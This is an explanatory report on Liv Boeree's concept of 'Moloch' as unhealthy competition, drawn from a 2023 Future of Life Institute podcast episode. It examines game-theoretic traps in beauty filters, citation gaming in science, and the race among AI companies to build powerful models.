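# Liv Boeree on Moloch and AI races: the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode of March 2023

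## The episode and what Boeree means by Moloch

Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and former professional poker player. She uses the name "Moloch" for a common kind of failure, in which people compete, each does what helps them win, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had done it. On 16 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from technologies such as AI and nuclear weapons, released a podcast episode about the idea, with Gus Docker as host. The episode page, Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), gives ten chapters:

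| Start | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Introduction | 1 min 57 s |
| 01:57 | What is Moloch? | 2 min 16 s |
| 04:13 | Beauty filters | 5 min 53 s |
| 10:06 | Science citations | 5 min 12 s |
| 15:18 | Resisting Moloch | 5 min 33 s |
| 20:51 | New institutions | 5 min 11 s |
| 26:02 | Moloch and WinWin | 2 min 39 s |
| 28:41 | Changing systems | 4 min 56 s |
| 33:37 | Artificial intelligence | 5 min 37 s |
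| 39:14 | AI acceleration | to the end |

Boeree's definition of Moloch takes a little over two minutes. The episode then covers two everyday cases and spends eighteen minutes on resisting bad competition or redesigning it. It discusses AI last, as another instance of a general pattern.

FLI offers the recording, but the transcript is still marked "Coming soon" on its page. Boeree's wording therefore has to come from transcribed interviews that cover the same ground. The fullest are the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Liv Boeree* from August 2022, Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023) and Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*.

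A second FLI episode, Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Poker, GPT-4, and the Future of AI* (2023), came out a week after the first and helps to date it. In the transcript, Boeree says that the demonstration of GPT-4, OpenAI's new language model, "was literally yesterday", and she mentions "the previous podcast where we talk about win-win". OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, and FLI's open letter asking AI labs to pause work on larger models came about a week later, according to the London Futurists podcast. So Boeree and Docker recorded the Moloch conversation by 15 March at the latest, when GPT-4 was at most a day old and the public argument about a pause had not begun.

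Boeree came to the subject through poker. According to *About Me*, she took a first-class degree in astrophysics at Manchester and discovered the game in 2005, when a television show put her through a poker bootcamp. She went on to win a European Poker Tour title and a World Series of Poker bracelet. In 2014 she and three other players founded Raising for Effective Giving, which has persuaded poker players to give more than $12 million to charities it considers highly cost-effective. She retired from professional poker in 2019 to work on global risks. Her short films *Moloch: The Beauty Wars* and *Moloch: The Media Wars* apply the idea to beauty filters and the news business. She now also hosts the Win-Win podcast, which almost certainly began after the FLI episode. Clearer Thinking described it as newly launched in November 2023, and in March Boeree introduced herself as a communicator and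 filmmaker without mentioning a podcast.

### From a demon to a game

In the Bible, Moloch is a god whose worshippers sacrifice children. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Boeree describes an ancient death cult that sacrificed its children in return for the power to win wars, though she adds that nobody knows whether the cult existed. She takes from the legend the idea of people sacrificing what they care about most for a competitive advantage.

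Her history then jumps to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927). Its hero goes below a splendid city, finds the machine that both runs the city and kills its workers, and sees it as Moloch. Allen Ginsberg took the figure from Lang, according to *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The word occurs 39 times in the second part of Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1955), where Moloch has machinery for a mind and money for blood. Two AI researchers, Batu El and James Zou, had used "Moloch's Bargain" in the title of a 2025 paper on language models that compete for audiences, which led the post's writer to look for the source and trace it to a blog.

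The blogger was Scott Alexander. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) wrote that capitalism was only part of what Ginsberg's Moloch stood for, though many readers equate the two. He read the poem as the answer to the question of who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it. His purest example is an imaginary country with two rules. Every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill any citizen who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate this, but they comply because the first to stop will die, so the system continues without a tyrant.

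Alexander describes fourteen real or stylised cases, including arms races, cancer and the US Congress, and calls them multipolar traps. In the typical trap, many actors compete for one thing and can do better at it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, so the rest have to follow. In the end, everyone is in about the same relative position as before but has lost what they sacrificed.

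Boeree calls the essay perhaps her favourite piece of writing, but her idea of Moloch differs from Alexander's in several ways. Some of his examples involve little competition, with a bad practice surviving because nobody can drop it alone, and his country of electric shocks involves none. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that for simplicity she prefers to keep the word for competitive systems with many agents, so her short definition is "the god of unhealthy competition". A trap often needs a few people selfish enough to make the first bad move, and she also counts that mindset as part of Moloch, whereas Alexander writes mostly about structure. Her opposite of Moloch is WinWin, an arrangement from which all sides gain, rather than Alexander's garden with a single gardener in charge.

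### The stadium

Boeree's favourite example of a trap is a seated crowd at a stadium concert. Some people at the front stand up for a better view, those behind them have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing, with tired legs and no better view than before. She doesn't use numbers, but simple ones can show the mechanism. Suppose standing reduces a person's comfort by 2, standing while everyone else sits improves their view by 5, and sitting while everyone else stands worsens it by 5.

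| | Everyone else sits | Everyone else stands |
|---|---|---|
| **You sit** | 0 | −5 |
| **You stand** | 3 | −2 |

Standing gets you 3 instead of 0 if the others sit, and −2 instead of −5 if they stand. You do better by 3 either way, so you stand. Everyone else faces the same payoffs and stands too, so everyone ends up with −2 when they could have had 0.

Suppose that when only some people stand, the view worsens in proportion to the share *f* of other people who are standing. Then a sitter gets −5*f* and a stander gets 3 − 5*f*. Standing is still worth 3 more at every value of *f*, and people who stand remain better off than they were at the start until 60% of the others have joined them. The early standers therefore gain, but at other people's expense. Each person who stands gains 3 and lowers everyone else's combined payoff by 5. In a crowd of 1,001, that is a loss of 0.005 per neighbour,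 too little for any one of them to complain about. Economists call this kind of loss, which falls on people other than the one who acts, an externality.

With only two people, this is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police press two prisoners to inform on each other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet. Game theorists call the selfish choice "defecting", and Boeree suggests thinking of Moloch as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. She adds the condition that they play only once. This matters because people who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, which strangers at a concert mostly can't do.

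The standing crowd is also in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Anyone who sits down alone drops from −2 to −5. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily harmful. Boeree's example on the Lex Fridman Podcast is rock, paper, scissors, where two players are in equilibrium if each picks at random, playing each move a third of the time, and neither is worse off for it. The stadium is a trap because everyone would prefer a different outcome but nobody can reach it alone.

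Boeree attributes the crowd's failure to sit down again partly to noise, which stops anyone from getting the word round. This makes the problem sound easier than it is, because communication alone wouldn't keep people seated. Suppose the band stops, the singer asks everyone to sit, and they do. The first person to stand up again goes from 0 to 3, and the whole thing restarts. Her other stock example, which she takes from Alexander, shows the same problem. Fish farmers on a lake would all earn more if each paid for a filter, since pollution cuts everyone's catch. But once they have all agreed to install filters and done so, each can save money by quietly switching theirs off.

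Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that his pessimism is no longer justified if people are 95% selfish rather than 100%. If people in the stadium counted other people's losses at 5% of their own, standing would be worth 3 minus 0.25, and everybody would still stand. They would have to count those losses at 60% before they stayed seated. The objection is stronger where a small private gain causes enormous damage. A 5% concern for others is enough to stop someone who knows that the harm to everyone else is more than twenty times their own gain. Whether a little concern for others is enough to prevent a trap therefore depends on the payoffs.

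### Healthy competition and zero-sum games

Boeree calls competition neutral in itself and, by and large, a force for progress. She judges it by whether each player's reward is aligned with the good of the whole. Her standard example of healthy competition is the Olympics. The number of medals is fixed, so athletes can win only at each other's expense, but the Games entertain most of the world. Another example is the race between rival teams at CERN to find the Higgs boson, an elementary particle.

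Healthy contests can become harmful. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, brought up doping, and Boeree replied that suspicion alone can start it. A runner who gives each of 30 rivals just a 5% chance of cheating should think it likely that at least one of them is cheating (the probability is about 79%). The runner can then easily conclude that racing honestly means losing.

Zero-sum games, in which gains and losses cancel out, differ from multipolar traps. Boeree calls poker the ultimate zero-sum game because her win is somebody else's loss. Poker can't be a multipolar trap for the people at the table because the chips one player loses go to another, so they can't all finish the night poorer. Everyone in the stadium crowd can finish worse off, whereas poker players can't, because each person who stands lowers the crowd's total by 2.

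Boeree admits that she uses "zero-sum" and "positive-sum" loosely. She told Hear This Idea that no real game is truly zero-sum, since two chess players may learn something or become friends, and that she calls a game positive-sum if it leaves the world better off. The textbook definition counts only the players' own payoffs. She prefers "healthy" and "unhealthy", partly because those words don't anger game theorists. Her host offered the better reason that a game can hold gains for everyone even if somebody defects in every equilibrium.

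The phrase "the good of the whole" is ambiguous because it depends on who counts. Greenberg noted in passing that the prisoner's dilemma is an odd parable, since the public may well want the prisoners to inform on each other. Similarly, two shops may be stuck in a price war that hurts their owners but benefits their customers. If the shops ended it by agreeing on prices, that would legally be a cartel in most countries. To call a competition Moloch, then, one has to show both that the competitors suffer and that outsiders don't gain more than the competitors lose. Boeree grants that this takes some moral philosophy, but trusts that most people can tell good competition from bad by intuition, as perhaps they can with addictive social media.

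### What the name is good for

Naming a demon doesn't explain anything. In the stadium example, the four payoffs explain what happens, and "Moloch did it" adds nothing to them. Some of the idea's admirers have been uneasy about this. In the essay *Moloch*, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute urged everyone to read Alexander, then said that any academic project on the subject would need a more respectable and boring title, something like "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors".

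That title is also a fair argument for personifying the problem as a demon. Boeree says people remember stories, so it helps to give a character to what she calls a "blind, dumb collection of economic forces", though she doesn't think it has agency. Alexander's defence is subtler. He argues that picturing the system as an agent makes you notice how far it is from being one.

A vivid name like Moloch is easy to apply too widely. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that Moloch is arguably *the* source of the world's biggest problems, and her examples ranged from climate change and deforestation to clickbait and the race among AI companies. When pressed for something that falls outside Moloch, she agreed that a serial killer would, but she couldn't say with any certainty whether violent belief systems do. It is sensible to use the name for a new case only once somebody can say what the players gain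 by defecting and what they would lose by stopping alone.

The more serious complaint is that blaming Moloch excuses people for what they do. The reply is that it shifts attention from bad people to bad incentives, which is where attention needs to be if replacing the people would change nothing. That reply is right for the stadium, because a new crowd would stand up too. *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a filmed conversation between Boeree and the social theorist Daniel Schmachtenberger, has a chapter on the question "Bad People or Bad System?"

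Boeree has used the idea both to excuse people and to blame them. In 2022 she said that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, was at the mercy of the game like everyone else. In the March 2023 follow-up she said that the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft were to some extent trapped, but also that they were "choosing to trap themselves". These judgements are hard to reconcile unless some traps are stronger than others, and on Clearer Thinking she says that they are. A Cold War government with ten nuclear weapons, facing a rival with a hundred, had little choice but to build more. An influencer can refuse to use beauty filters, as Boeree did, and she says she gained followers by making a point of it. On this view, blame depends on how much someone would lose by stepping out, so a person in the stadium, who would lose only a better view, has a much weaker excuse than the government.

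## Two everyday cases: beauty filters and science citations

Boeree set out her argument about beauty filters on the Lex Fridman Podcast, seven months before the FLI episode. In her example, an aspiring model who wants to become famous on Instagram has to post more attractive pictures than her rivals. Better make-up techniques helped, and then filters made it possible to improve a face at the touch of a button. The first people to use them got more likes. As edited faces became common, unedited ones began to look plain beside them, and other users felt they had to edit too. Once everyone edits, nobody stands out by editing, and everyone has a harder standard to meet.

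Boeree herself felt tempted to use beauty filters while trying to build up her Instagram account. On Clearer Thinking, she added that when she put a filter on a photo she really liked, she stopped liking the original.

That last detail describes a different harm from the rest of the argument. A filter can hurt other people, who compare themselves with the edited picture, but it can also hurt its user, who compares the picture with their own reflection. Only the harm to others can create a multipolar trap, because if the filter harms only its user, the user can stop and be better off whatever everyone else does.

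The technology was changing quickly. Two weeks before the episode, Fortune's *TikTokers are right to be horrified by the new Bold Glamour filter* (2023) said it was fair to speak of "psychological warfare". It quoted the writer Sophia Smith Galer, who thought "filter" was the wrong word for something closer to the image alteration used in cinema.

### What the studies found

People do see a benefit from editing their selfies. In *Digital selfie editing shows sex specific associations* (2025), participants gave their faces an average satisfaction score of 54.8 in unedited selfies and 66.1 in edited ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Men and women edited to the same extent.

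An older experiment gives the clearest evidence of harm to others. In *Picture Perfect*, Mariska Kleemans and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 144 girls aged 14 to 18 to look at either original Instagram selfies or retouched and reshaped versions. The girls who saw the edited versions felt worse about their own bodies afterwards, especially if they tended to compare themselves with others. The girls also rated the edited pictures more highly than the originals. The edits therefore won approval for the person pictured while harming the viewer, as Boeree's argument requires. However, the experiment measured only the immediate effect.

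People may find it harder to dismiss comparisons when the faces belong to friends. *Selfie-Viewing and Facial Dissatisfaction among Emerging Adults* notes that traditional media show models and celebrities, whereas nearly 70% of contacts on the Chinese app WeChat come from users' personal networks.

*Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term evidence from 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35, surveyed twice, six months apart. Among women who began equally anxious about their looks, those whose filter use was one standard deviation higher were 0.45 standard deviations more anxious at the second survey. Anxiety also predicted later filter use, with a coefficient of 0.28. These results fit a vicious circle, but a general tendency to worry, which the study didn't measure, could produce both. The averages also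 don't show a race speeding up, since filter use barely changed over the six months and anxiety fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The evidence is weakest on whether filters shift people's idea of a normal face. Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, showed people strongly blurred or sharpened photos of celebrities, then asked them to pick the original from a pair in which one photo was slightly altered. Beauty filters blur skin to smooth it. People's choices shifted towards whatever they had just seen, and the shift appeared after five minutes but, oddly, not after three seconds. It also appeared when the first photos were upside down, and it carried over from one celebrity to another. The researchers concluded that general visual processing explained the shift, and found no substantial evidence that memory for faces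 had changed. The task also didn't test which photo looked good, which is what Boeree's argument concerns.

Other results limit the claim further. *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem* (2023) cites earlier work in which editing photos affected people's dissatisfaction with their faces but not with their bodies. Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, searched two databases for research on AI-enhanced images of oneself and found only eight studies that met their criteria. None measured positive body image, so this research could hardly have detected a benefit.

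### Would users prefer a world without filters?

For filters to be a trap, the people who use them must also prefer a world in which nobody does. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that most women, if polled, would say filters don't make them feel better about themselves, and that the vast majority of people would have refused them if they had seen where things were heading. She cited no poll. Ma and colleagues mention a UK survey in which about 90% of young women said they filtered or edited photos before posting, but people would do this whether they enjoyed it or felt forced to, so the survey can't show whether they would prefer a world without filters.

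The closest test concerns whole platforms. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) offered college students money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But like the stadium crowd, they preferred that everyone stop, and would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

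This result makes Boeree's guess about filters more believable but doesn't confirm it. A student may want Instagram gone because it takes up the evening, yet have no objection to filters. Some users enjoy filters, and others may value a quick way to hide a spot. Running the same experiment on filters alone would show how many people feel trapped. For now, there is good evidence that editing benefits the people who do it and some evidence that it harms others, but it is still an assumption that users share a preference for a world without it.

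### Rules for filters

Since July 2022, Norway has required advertisers to put a standard label on pictures in which they have altered a body's shape, size or skin. The rule covers influencers' paid posts but not ordinary users' selfies. In November 2024, TikTok announced that it would stop under-18s from using effects that enlarge eyes, plump lips or smooth skin, but would still allow obviously humorous ones such as animal ears. Neither measure had a comparison group that would make its effect easy to isolate.

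Labels are easier to test, and the results are discouraging. In *Digital modification and body image on social media* (2022), Marika Tiggemann reviewed the experiments and concluded that telling viewers about the editing does little to protect them. This is unsurprising if filters are a trap, because knowing that everyone else edits doesn't make an unedited face more competitive and may make it feel riskier to post. Ma and colleagues found a possible sign of this: the link between fearing other people's judgement and later filter use was stronger among women who knew more about how media images are made. However, this was the only one of three such tests to reach significance, so it needs repeating. TikTok's rule at least removes the option of defecting for a whole group at once, provided that teenagers give their real ages and don't edit elsewhere.

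### Citations as a score

The episode's other everyday case is science citations. Scientists cite earlier papers to show what their work builds on, and universities and funders count those citations to decide whom to hire and support. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Boeree described many competitors chasing a few simple numbers as a "guaranteed recipe" for a race to the bottom. She was talking about likes and retweets, but citation counts fit the description. She also said that her physics degree had taught her how to cram and please an examiner, but she was less sure that it had given her lasting knowledge.

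Trueblood and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, note that systems of academic credit often prioritise prestigious publications, citations and impact factors (the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive). Scientists can raise their citation counts slowly, by doing better work, or quickly, by citing their own papers and trading citations with friends. If everyone takes the quick route, the same number of jobs go to roughly the same people, and hiring committees learn less from citation counts than before.

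Journals and universities compete too. An essay from Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for open inquiry in universities, says that editors now routinely make authors cite the journal's own papers or face rejection, and that some universities pay publication bounties larger than a salary. It also says the average social science paper has more than five times as many references as in the 1960s. Some of that growth must be innocent, since there is far more to cite and it is far easier to find. *Fraud by Numbers*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls this kind of gaming "postproduction misconduct" to distinguish it from older frauds such as inventing data. Such gaming can give even sound research a false score.

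### How bad methods spread without cheating

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath went further in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), arguing that rewards for output can ruin the research itself even if every scientist is honest. They simulated 100 laboratories that test new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort reduces false positives but also reduces the number of studies a lab completes per period, which is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(*e*). If *W* is the chance of detecting a true effect, the chance of a false positive is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

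With *W* at 0.8, these formulas give the following results for a careful lab and for the most careless one possible:

| Per period | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies completed | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a false positive when the hypothesis is false | 5% | 67% |
| True positive findings | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| False positive findings | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Share of positive findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

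The careless lab has almost nine times as many positive findings to publish. It even makes more true discoveries, though nobody could tell them apart from the false ones.

In each period of the simulation, an old lab closed and a lab with many publications founded a new one, which inherited the parent lab's methods with small random changes. Effort started at 75 and sank towards the minimum over time, until most published findings were false, though no lab planned this. Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat each other's studies, and penalized the original lab for a failed replication by 100 times the reward for a new finding. This slowed the decline but did not stop it.

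The model shows what could happen, and how fast it happens depends on numbers its makers chose. They also collected 44 reviews of statistical power, published between 1960 and 2011, and found that studies in the social and behavioural sciences had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over the period. That is what one would expect if careful methods brought no advantage, but it isn't evidence of a decline.

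Another gap is that the model rewards publications, while the complaint is about citations. Citations could correct the problem if scientists cited only work that held up. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy checked this in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021) and found what the title states. Even after a replication had failed, only 12% of the papers citing the original acknowledged the failure.

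### Italy changes the rules

Italy provides something closer to a natural experiment. A 2010 law created a national qualification that academics need before they can become professors. In the sciences, candidates in the first round generally had to beat the median of existing professors on two of three measures: articles, citations and the *h*-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Self-citations counted. But if candidates and professors all add ten citations to their own work, the median also rises by ten and the same candidates pass.

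In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019), Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich looked for an effect by measuring each country's "inwardness", the share of citations to its papers that come from its own researchers, across the G10 group of rich countries from 2000 to 2016. Italy's inwardness moved in step with the others' before the reform. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by about 8 percentage points, roughly 4 more than the average rise elsewhere, and the pattern held in most fields. International collaboration also raises the measure, because a joint paper counts as domestic for every country involved, but Italy collaborated abroad less than most of the group.

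The timing and breadth of the change make gaming the most likely explanation. But inwardness doesn't distinguish a scientist's self-citations from favours between colleagues or honest citations of a fellow Italian's work, so the study doesn't show how many Italian scientists were gaming the system.

Incentives don't excuse every researcher who pads a reference list. In his 2018 essay *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni attacked colleagues who blame publish-or-perish pressure for sloppy work. The charge is fair against a tenured professor, who would lose very little by stopping. It is harsher on a junior researcher who is a few citations short of a threshold.

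### The case for counting, and attempts to stop

Committees count citations partly to save time, since reading the work of 200 applicants takes weeks and sorting them by *h*-index takes minutes. Counting was also expected to be fairer. According to an essay quoted in Language Hat's *How citations ruined science*, scientific life used to be structured by personal reputation and mutual acquaintance, which favours people with connections. Farid Zaid, a critic of metrics, grants that they offered the hope of replacing ambiguous peer judgement with a transparent meritocracy.

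A threshold that people can game may still be better than a committee that favors its members' relatives, which was a serious concern in Italy. Stefano Allesina's *Measuring nepotism through shared last names* (2011) examined all 61,340 Italian academics and found that 9 of 28 disciplines had significantly fewer distinct surnames than chance would produce, a sign that professors were hiring their relatives.

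The main reform efforts try to reduce the weight given to citation metrics without banning them. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, calls on institutions not to judge individual scientists by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. It still allows institutions to count citations to a scientist's own articles, so much of the incentive to game the metrics can remain. Naked Capitalism's *Why Won't Academia Let Go of 'Publish or Perish'?* (2022) also mentions the Hong Kong Principles, which encourage institutions to use a broader range of measures. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), set up in 2022, go further by committing to rely mainly on expert judgement and to abandon inappropriate uses of both the impact factor and the *h*-index.

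Practice has been slower to change. Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion. But Erin McKiernan and colleagues (2019) read promotion guidelines from universities in the United States and Canada six years after DORA and found that 40% of the research-intensive universities still mentioned the impact factor, and most of those encouraged its use. CoARA's members are still carrying out their plans, so it is too early to say whether their scientists cite or publish differently. Expert judgement will also bring back some of the cost and favouritism that made counting attractive.

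Scientists nevertheless have an advantage over Instagram users because somebody wrote their rules. Italy's government chose the thresholds and can replace them for every candidate at once. A single university has less freedom because its young researchers will apply for jobs at places that still count citations, so universities have good reason to change together through a coalition.

No comparable body sets the standard of beauty. Platforms influence it somewhat by choosing which effects to offer and which pictures to promote. *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?* (2026) argues that beautifying software narrows the ideal by turning it into settings that favour thin, pale and young faces. In January 2025 Meta removed all Instagram effects made by outside developers, including many beauty filters. But users could still edit a picture in another app before uploading it, and the likes still came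 from other users, whose tastes Meta can't control.

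## The race among AI companies

Boeree's last case is the AI industry, where the losses could be far larger than damaged self-image or misleading citation counts. Her comments come from the follow-up episode, which this report uses in place of the closing chapters of the Moloch conversation. When Docker asked her whether an arms race explained why companies were releasing language models so early, she replied that it was "almost entirely the explanation".

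Boeree said the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft had raised a lot of capital and felt they had to justify it, so they released models that they didn't yet understand. She had some sympathy for them, but much less for an arrangement in which they get money, fame and public adoration if things go well, while humanity and the biosphere suffer if things go badly. She called this "arguably one of the most reprehensible things anyone could do". She was talking mainly about OpenAI, whose leaders, in her view, said the right things about safety while releasing models earlier and earlier. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had impressed her so far.

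Competing with rivals and putting others at risk are separate problems, though. An AI company with no competitors could still endanger other people, just as a factory with no competitors can still pollute a river. If the company's leaders don't care about the risks, removing their rivals won't make them careful. Moloch explains the behaviour of AI companies only if their leaders do care and would slow down if their rivals did.

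Docker presented OpenAI's side, which he said wasn't necessarily his own. In this view, OpenAI trains its models on people's ratings of their answers and learns from its mistakes. He also asked what is so dangerous about text when a person could have typed any of it into a Word document.

Boeree answered the point about text with the example of phishing, in which criminals write messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords. A person usually had to write each message, but a language model could write better ones in enormous numbers, and a criminal could train it on text about the intended victim. Companies couldn't be relied on to keep such tools to themselves, since the parameters of Facebook's LLaMA model had just leaked onto the internet. Docker added that although a model costs millions of dollars to train, anyone with a copy of LLaMA could run it on a laptop. Boeree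 also feared that people who let a machine do their reading and writing would get worse at thinking, much as Google Maps had weakened her ability to find her way around a city.

Her last answer was that large models develop abilities that even their makers can't predict, so terrible damage might happen before anyone could reverse it. Only this answer deals with learning from mistakes. Trial and error works when the errors are small enough to recover from, and society as a whole could recover from the errors of 2023. In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the AI podcast series The Last Invention, Boeree herself called the damage from several botched releases fairly limited, though she also mentioned a boy's suicide, for which she partly blamed a chatbot.

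In that interview, Boeree also explains what a company would lose by slowing down alone, which is missing from the 2023 argument. She says she knows lab leaders who would like to test their products for longer. If they did, they might lose engineers who want to work on the latest models.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

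A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

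*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, or, rearranged, *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader picks the highest safety that keeps the runner-up behind, which is *D*/*e*, as in the paper. A leader whose lead is at least as large as *e* can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would lower the chance of disaster to 50%.

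This is a trap in Boeree's sense. With enmity at 0.8, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the runner-up's is 0.05. If both had kept to complete safety, the same team would have won, but the leader would have received 1 and the runner-up 0.2. As in the stadium, the teams sacrifice something they both value and end up in the same order.

The result also weakens Boeree's moral charge. The winner in this model suffers as much as anyone else from a disaster, yet still accepts a 75% chance of one. Strongly disliking the idea of a rival winning is enough to make leaders behave recklessly, even if they care about the risk.

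Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a case with maximum enmity, in which capability is spread evenly from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
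| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two teams in a larger field tend to be more closely matched. Information about capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close, or that it is weak itself, has a reason to cut corners.

One exception is a race between two teams with enmity at 0.5 and capability ranging from 0 to 1, where disaster is less likely when all capabilities are public (42%) than when each team knows only its own (56%). Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

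*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. But when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on the runner-up, so dozens of distant followers matter less than one close rival.

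### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The teams in this model can't decline to build. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, thinks having that option changes the game. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes an ordinary arms race in which each player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. Building alone therefore gains a player 9 overall, and if both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building, whether or not the other builds.

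Grace then supposes that any building at all brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, which costs each player 10. Your expected payoffs become:

| | The other player passes | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You pass** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Now each player wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a hare if they expect the other to. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both players build and one where both pass, because in either case neither player wants to switch alone. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of destruction, so mutual restraint can hold once *p* is above 45%. Grace says she made the numbers up, and her point is only that nobody should assume the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

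*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works out the threshold in general. Let *W* be the value of winning, *H* the harm from disaster, and *p* the chance of disaster. Building alone then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pH*, compared with 0 if nobody builds, so it is the worse option when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *H*). This threshold is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

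The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement. Ash argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is the same act as using it. If a rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it, you have already lost and can't retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. But a 50% threshold assumes that disaster would be no worse than winning would be good, which few people would accept on behalf of humanity.

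Ash's point about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because in a stag hunt it makes sense to pass only if you trust the other player to pass too. Suppose disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, losing is as bad as winning is good, and the chance of disaster is 20%. Passing makes sense only if you think the other player is at least 44% likely to pass. If the chance of disaster is 12%, you would need to be 81% sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted in 2024 that rivals could ever trust each other that much, since breaking an agreement would be so easy and tempting.

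Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that a state probably couldn't hide a project of the necessary size. Supporters of racing also assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a nuclear-armed rival might attack to stop the project, and a system able to defeat a superpower's army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it.

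Which game the companies are playing may also depend on whose payoffs we use. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author conceded that the heads of AI companies might well think this way. For such a person *W* is enormous, and *H* is their own death plus however much they care about everyone else's. The race could then be a stag hunt for the public and a prisoner's dilemma for the people running it. In that case, Boeree's complaint about private gains and shared risks would explain why leaders keep going when the rest of us would rather they stopped.

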